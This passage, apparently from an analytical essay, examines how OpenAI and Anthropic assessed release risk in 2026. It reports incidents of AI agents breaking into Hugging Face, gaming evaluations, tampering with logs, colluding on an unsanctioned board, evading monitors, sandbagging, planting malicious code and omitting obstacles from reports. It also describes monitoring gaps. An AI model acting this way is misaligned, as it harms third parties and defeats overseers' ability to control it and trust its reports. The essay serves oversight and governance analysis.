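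The second danger was that the model would do harm without being asked. OpenAI's evidence included tests based on the Hugging Face break-in. These tests gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

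OpenAI added a system that monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools, and that can stop it. But OpenAI's own tests gave reasons to doubt this monitoring. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could sandbag without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

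GPT-6.2 Astra was a harder case on several of these points. Mowshowitz summarises what OpenAI reported about it:

- Its resistance to jailbreaks had slipped, so OpenAI adjusted what it refuses, which partly made up for the loss.
- It showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.
- In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.
- It did about as well on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

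Mowshowitz thinks that similar alignment scores from a more capable and more test-aware model mean that OpenAI is losing ground. His argument is good, because if a misaligned model has become more likely to recognise a test and pass it, the same score is weaker evidence that the model is aligned. In effect, OpenAI had already responded to this concern by applying what it called its strongest safeguards yet. Those safeguards may well have been enough, but the release depended more heavily on classifiers and account controls than the September release had.

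OpenAI concluded from its September tests that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's written reasoning. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and expects such monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most, though for now monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape. Both Astra models were harder to monitor than their predecessors in OpenAI's tests, so the company will probably need to replace the monitoring part of its case sooner than the rest.

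### Counting competitors' models

The argument for judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning only the risk it adds to that from other available systems, is that withholding the model protects people only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. If they can, the public loses the model's benefits and gains almost no safety. Anthropic extends the argument to development, saying that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

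The objection is that every developer can reason this way while the total risk rises. Suppose two companies have equivalent models, and releasing either one alone would raise the yearly chance of some attack by 3 percentage points, while releasing both would raise it by 3.5. Each company thinks the benefits of its own model justify 1 point of risk. If each expects the other to release, each calculates a marginal risk of 0.5 points and releases its model. Together they have accepted 3.5 points of risk for benefits that they think justify only 2. Their marginal figures add up to 1 point, so neither company counted the other 2.5.

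If each company instead expected the other to hold back, it would estimate a marginal risk of 3 points and hold back too. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the companies expect of each other. The marginal argument is much stronger when the competing model is already available than when a developer only predicts its release, because a prediction that everyone will release can be self-fulfilling.

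Risk can also rise in small steps. If ten developers each release a model in turn, and each model adds half a point to the existing risk, the total rises by 5 points. Because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, trust between companies wouldn't solve this, but a fixed baseline would. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so competitors' later releases can't make a dangerous model look ordinary.

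OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, provided that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. This last condition is fairly weak, since a company could keep reducing its safeguards as a careless rival did, as long as its own stayed slightly stronger. The public announcement is a better protection because it lets outsiders object.

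Competitors could also affect an ordinary release decision without anyone outside OpenAI knowing. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, one of the factors it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much difference that made.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how Anthropic's position changed. Its first policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version also allowed this when a competitor was passing one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3 made the conditional nature of its commitments explicit by turning many of the stronger measures into recommendations for the whole industry.

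Under version 3.1, extra duties apply if Anthropic concludes that systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. The risk report must then compare Anthropic with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, state the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the Board and the Trust must approve.

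This makes the reasoning easier to see and criticise. But Anthropic decides whether the absolute risk is high, and none of these duties apply if it concludes that the risk is low. Executives who wanted to avoid a difficult Board meeting would have a reason to prefer the lower rating.

Williams and Freund worry that the company would attract less attention by reporting unacceptable risk than by pausing. They still prefer the new policy to a pause commitment with an escape clause, because the clause would have encouraged the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They are probably right about that incentive, though the new policy leaves some of it in place.

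Anthropic has also made three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
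| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The second commitment addresses the problem of the two companies, since each would hold back if it could see the other being careful. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about its rivals, and they publish little. Neither of the first two commitments covers the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careful and others aren't.

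Both also depend on a model being "highly capable", which in version 3.1 means that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. In November, Anthropic declined to treat this threshold as crossed. The answer to the dispute over how fast its research was going therefore helps determine when the company has promised to wait.

### How independent the reviewers are

The same definition helps determine when outside review is required. Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a risk report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic decides whether each condition is met, although its staff can see the unredacted report and object. Williams and Freund conclude that the company will mostly be "grading its own homework".

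Anthropic has had METR and other outside reviewers examine several of its reports, though the rule did not require it to. Voluntary access is still fragile, because a company can withdraw it when a review would be most embarrassing.

When the rule applies, the terms are fairly good. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They must have no financial interest in the company, and the people involved must have no close personal relationships with anyone there. They can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information, and they must say whether any redaction matters to their disagreements. But the policy excludes only reviewers who depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so an organisation that gets most of its income from them could still qualify.

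A review of Anthropic's report currently comes too late to hold up a release. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the Board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the executives have made their decision and the model may be in use. A critical review can still change the next decision or embarrass the company into reversing this one. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

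A favourable review is stronger evidence when the reviewer had more access. Suppose a reviewer with full access would object to 70% of unsound risk reports and 10% of sound ones. If that reviewer raises no objection, the odds that the report is unsound fall by a factor of 3. A reviewer who sees only the finished report might object to 25% of unsound reports and the same 10% of sound ones, in which case the odds would fall by a factor of only 1.2. Press coverage could truthfully describe both as independent reviews that found no problems.

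Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed-up, so the public must take METR's word for much of it. That is still much better than taking the developer's word. Anthropic has legitimate reasons to hide some details, such as trade secrets and information that attackers could use, but these are often the details that show how fast its models are improving.

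A reviewer who needs continued access also has a reason to soften its criticism. METR's record is some evidence against this worry, since Anthropic gave METR deeper access after METR rejected the company's February argument on automated research. But one relationship can't show how other companies would treat a critic.

Outside review is mostly optional at OpenAI. Its framework provides for independent tests of a model's abilities or safeguards when the company decides that a deployment warrants them and suitable testers are available. The Safety Advisory Group may also ask for an independent expert opinion.

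Insiders are also under commercial pressure. The chief executives who make the final decisions also answer for revenue, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public the same month it released Mythos 5.2. Staff can partly offset this pressure. Anthropic lets them report breaches of the policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. They know far more than any outside reviewer, but those who own shares would also gain from a successful release. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its main procedures, but the check doesn't assess whether its decisions were right.

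### What the law requires before release

The EU and California mainly require developers of frontier models to assess the risks, write down their reasoning and show it to somebody. Neither requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in it. Developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties and takes effect in January 2027.

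The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers that follow the Code of Practice give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified.

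OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets both sets of rules. OpenAI writes a justification of why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This requirement is useful. For GPT-6 Astra, for example, a sensible condition would have been a later version becoming easier to jailbreak. When GPT-6.2 did, OpenAI would have had to justify the risks again. The framework also sorts models into risk tiers, and its top tier for hacking uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold. OpenAI can still release a model that reaches that tier if it shows that the remaining risk is within acceptable levels, which it sets itself.

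The EU has much stronger powers if it disagrees. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The Commission can use these powers against models already on sale, but developers don't have to wait for its decision before launching a model.

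## Changing the assessment after release

A release decision that was right when the developer made it can later become wrong. Attackers study the safeguards, and other people build new tools around the model. The developer also sees how the model behaves in situations its testers never tried.

### Why the decision stays open

Deployment quickly produces far more observations than testing. By the rule of three, a harmful behaviour that never appeared in the roughly 4,100 sessions of Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.1 could still occur about 7,000 times a day in a service with 10 million daily conversations.

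Safeguards also weaken as people learn how to bypass them. Commenting on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, thezvi wrote that the UK's AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and doubted that even the institute was near the limit of what attackers could find. Bugs can weaken safeguards too. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic rewrites some of Fable 5's visible working so that competitors can't train their own models on it, but a bug weakened this protection for a few days after launch.

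A new tool can make an old result wrong even if the model and its safeguards stay the same, as Project Naptime's scaffolding did with GPT-4 Turbo's hacking score.

Reassessment can also justify looser safeguards. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic says it wants to widen access by improving its classifiers, although Fable 5 still passed requests in fields such as virology to another model.

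### Safety cases kept current

Airlines track hazards and performance figures for as long as their aircraft fly. Some safety researchers have proposed doing the same with safety cases. The developer turns each important assumption into something it can measure, called an indicator, and decides beforehand which value would mean that the argument no longer holds. When the indicator reaches that trigger value, the developer has to change the system or the argument. An invented example for a public chatbot might look like this:

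| Assumption | Indicator | Trigger value | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers rarely get past the classifiers | Confirmed bypasses in a month | 6 | Tighten the classifiers and account checks |
| Users have no better tools than the testers had | Score on the original hacking tasks with the best public tools | 10 points above the original score | Restrict advanced features to vetted users and retest |
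| The classifiers cover all traffic | Share of planted harmful requests that they block | Under 99% on any route into the model | Close that route until staff fix it |
| Nobody can use the model for a mass-casualty attack | Credible evidence of a serious attempt with substantial help from the model | 1 case | Withdraw the model pending a review |

The developer can estimate how well a trigger would work before adopting it. Suppose the safety case assumes an average of two bypasses a month, and the trigger is six or more in a month. If bypasses are independent, the chance of reaching six at the assumed rate is less than 2%, so the trigger would give a false alarm about once in five years. If the true rate rose to eight a month, the trigger would detect the change in the first month 81% of the time. A trigger of three would detect it 99% of the time, but would give a false alarm about one month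 in three.

Agreeing on the response beforehand matters because withdrawing a model becomes harder once customers depend on it. Staff on duty should be able to take the first steps without waiting for an executive meeting, but lifting a restriction could require a full review.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, keeps the regular risk reports. These update the whole argument every few months, but they are a poor substitute for triggers. In August, for example, Anthropic wrote that stronger protection against the danger that models might plant backdoors in code should be possible, and that it would invest in it if necessary. thezvi asked the company to say when it would be necessary and what it would then do.

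Most of these responses are useless once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. New evidence can then improve only later decisions, so the developer has to allow for years of improvement in tools when deciding whether to publish.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was evaluating on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs.

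About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the scoring worked. At least one agent recognised that another was behaving maliciously and decided not to take part.

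The message board made the danger much greater than tests of single agents would suggest. If each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its test environment, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds it. If the agents are isolated, the likely result is one or two escapes, but if they can talk, all 1,200 may soon know the method.

The incident also weakens evidence from logs. METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. A reviewer who counts misbehaviour in such records needs another source, such as network traffic, to check what the agents did.

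The investigation was independent but small. Three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at July 7 to 13, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A commenter on the LessWrong version still objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get.

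OpenAI paused some training and added monitoring before it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic also revised its assessment that summer, although its models had not attacked Hugging Face. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk of its models sabotaging an organisation in ways that could lead to catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". In April, assessing Mythos Preview, it kept "very low" but said the risk was higher than for earlier models and that it needed to speed up its work on protections. The summary of the Mythos 5 system card first gave the risk as "low", but Anthropic corrected this to "very low" on June 25 to match the rest of the document. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in the new Risk Report on August 14.

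Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". By then, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic had disclosed three break-ins by its own models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* identifies a separate disclosure, by the AI Security Institute, as the main reason.

Between July 25 and 28, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, after removing their usual safeguards and deliberately giving them internet access. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets on its own initiative. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project inside a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve the change. These results are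 weak evidence about ordinary use, where safeguards are on, but strong evidence that Mythos 5 will sometimes attack targets nobody assigned to it. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its report.

The company thought its formal arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating. But the rating should also allow for the chance that the arguments are flawed, as Ord and colleagues' formula does. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% if the arguments are sound and 5% if they are flawed. A reviewer who sees a 1% chance of a flaw should estimate the risk at about 0.15%. If surprises over the summer raise the chance of a flaw to 10%, the estimate rises to about 0.6%, even though the arguments themselves haven't changed.

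thezvi accepts that reasoning but has a better objection to the old rating. One of Anthropic's eight claims was that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". The total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the argument could never have supported an overall rating of "very low". thezvi leans towards "medium".

Anthropic published the report with Claude's own review of it, which disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the rating. Their disagreement makes it less likely that the change was a formality.

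### A rating that moved without moving a release

Anthropic did change some of its conduct. It searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar break-ins, and by September it was using a stronger model for its main monitoring of internal use. Both steps responded to particular problems and would have been sensible under either rating.

On September 1, 18 days after the rating rose, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the first model to beat Mythos Preview on the company's tests of covert capabilities. One of those tests, LinuxArena, measures how often a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor detecting it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with extended thinking off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview had reached 15% in both settings, but against the weaker monitor Anthropic used at the time. Anthropic concluded that the new model wasn't significantly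 better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been when it was deployed, and left the rating at "low".

Keeping a decision after a rating changes can show that the decision was robust. If a company would accept any risk up to 1%, a rise from 0.15% to 0.6% is no reason to stop releasing models. But the margin for error has shrunk from almost sevenfold to less than twofold, so the company should probably test more often and plan what it will do if the risk rises again.

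Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic was in that position. thezvi knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium". The extra duties in version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy began only when the company judged the absolute risk across the industry to be high, so a move from "very low" to "low" had no automatic consequence. It is also unclear what stealth score would have stopped the September release, given that 22% did not. Continuing may have been the right choice, but this looks more like a missing trigger for changing course than a demonstrably robust decision. Anthropic could fix this by stating, with each rating, what it would do if the next rating were higher.

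Anthropic did pause general releases of new advanced models on November 30, but by then it had also released Fable 5.2.

### Eleven months without biology classifiers

Anthropic became less sure of an argument in the misalignment case, while in its assessment of biological weapons it found that a factual claim it had relied on was wrong.

In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and listed its classifiers among its main protections. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the August report disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, which produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant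 only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nobody was warned.

The February report hadn't considered these platforms. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even an attacker with basic technical training. Anthropic conceded that such a person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. An attacker who knew about this gap had a reason to join the 50,000, so it would be a mistake to treat them as a random sample of the public.

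Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the safeguards. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The 378 flagged tests show that Sonnet 5 could recognise harmful requests, but calculating the share it caught would also require knowing how many such tests it missed.

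Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still retroactively raised its February rating from "very low" to "low". This was right, because the absence of harm doesn't make the original assessment correct. The discovery also suggested, in the company's words, "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Planting a harmful request on each platform every week would probably have exposed this gap in May 2025.

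The rating for novel weapons has the opposite problem, because someone comparing only the ratings would miss that Anthropic's view of its models had changed. In February, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups develop such weapons. By August, it thought its models might give significant help to the relevant attackers. But it had also changed the threshold from AI that can "significantly help" them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The rating stayed at "low", with substantial uncertainty, which stronger safeguards may justify.

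### What "no incident so far" is worth

Suppose a dangerous model would cause λ serious incidents on average over some period, that a safe one would cause none, and that a share d of incidents comes to light. If the incidents are independent, the likelihood ratio of a period with no known incident is

e^(−λd)

A reviewer starts with a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, meaning it would cause two serious incidents a year. Over six months, the expected number of incidents from a dangerous model, λ, is 1. If six months pass with no reported incidents and every incident would have been detected, the probability that the model is dangerous falls to 3.9%. If only one in ten would have been detected, it falls only to 9.1%, so the lack of reports provides very little evidence of safety. For a catastrophe that even a dangerous model would cause only once in 1,000 years, six months without one is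 almost no evidence, even with perfect detection. Near misses and failed safeguards are more useful evidence about such risks because they happen more often.

Often only a small share of incidents is discovered. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's main monitoring reads some kinds of internal traffic in full but only 0.2% of others, and the incidents behind the new misalignment rating were in traffic sampled at 0.2%. If the sampling is random, the monitor has an 18% chance of reading at least one request from an attack that takes 100. A second stage removes false alarms, but thezvi notes that in two categories it also removed most of the real alarms. Staff read about 50 cases a week.

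Several problems surfaced by means other than routine monitoring. An employee whose AI use nobody monitored gave an agent an open-ended task, and the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks. Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of other people's computing jobs, apparently by mistake. An outside tip revealed that contractors had obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview. These cases show that routine monitoring can miss serious problems, though it may have caught many smaller ones that attracted less attention.

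Incidents can also take months to discover, as Anthropic's break-ins did. Recent months therefore tend to look safer than they were, and reviewers should give them less weight until the searches have covered them.

Records of misuse have a similar limitation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biology. In every case, the company detected and disrupted the activity. Such cases are good evidence of what attackers try, but not of how many succeed unnoticed. The number of cases also depends on detection as well as on the amount of misuse. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests. That should raise the detection rate, so a later rise in recorded misuse wouldn't by itself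 mean that the models had become more dangerous.

Developers also choose much of what they publish. Williams and Freund point out that risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Suppose two companies each have 20 serious incidents. One finds and publishes ten, and the other finds two and publishes one. The more careful company looks ten times as dangerous. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failed safeguards. The lack of such accounts is poor evidence that the rivals' safeguards worked.

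People can also get used to alarming results. Anthropic disclosed that it had repeatedly and accidentally let models' written reasoning influence their training rewards, which can teach models to hide what they are thinking. This affected 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. The company had believed that it had removed almost all the causes, and then found more. thezvi found the report moderately reassuring overall, having expected mistakes at least as bad. That is a correct way to update from a low expectation, but if expectations fall after each report, a steadily worsening record can keep reassuring people. Trigger values set in advance help prevent this because they don't change with readers' expectations.

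### Duties to report incidents

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and deaths or injuries resulting from stolen model weights or a loss of control. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

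The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
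| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These duties leave gaps. A break-in that injures nobody probably falls under the Californian law only through its clause on deception. It fits more easily into the EU's category of cybersecurity breaches, but the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and many of the 2026 incidents happened at that stage. The eleven months without biology classifiers may not count under either set of rules, because Anthropic found no resulting harm. The deadlines also run from discovery, so a developer with poor monitoring will have fewer incidents to report.

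Neither set of rules requires an independent investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log all such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. For now, outsiders mostly have to ask companies for information. On August 10, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic about its three break-ins and complained that the company had not released the relevant logs.
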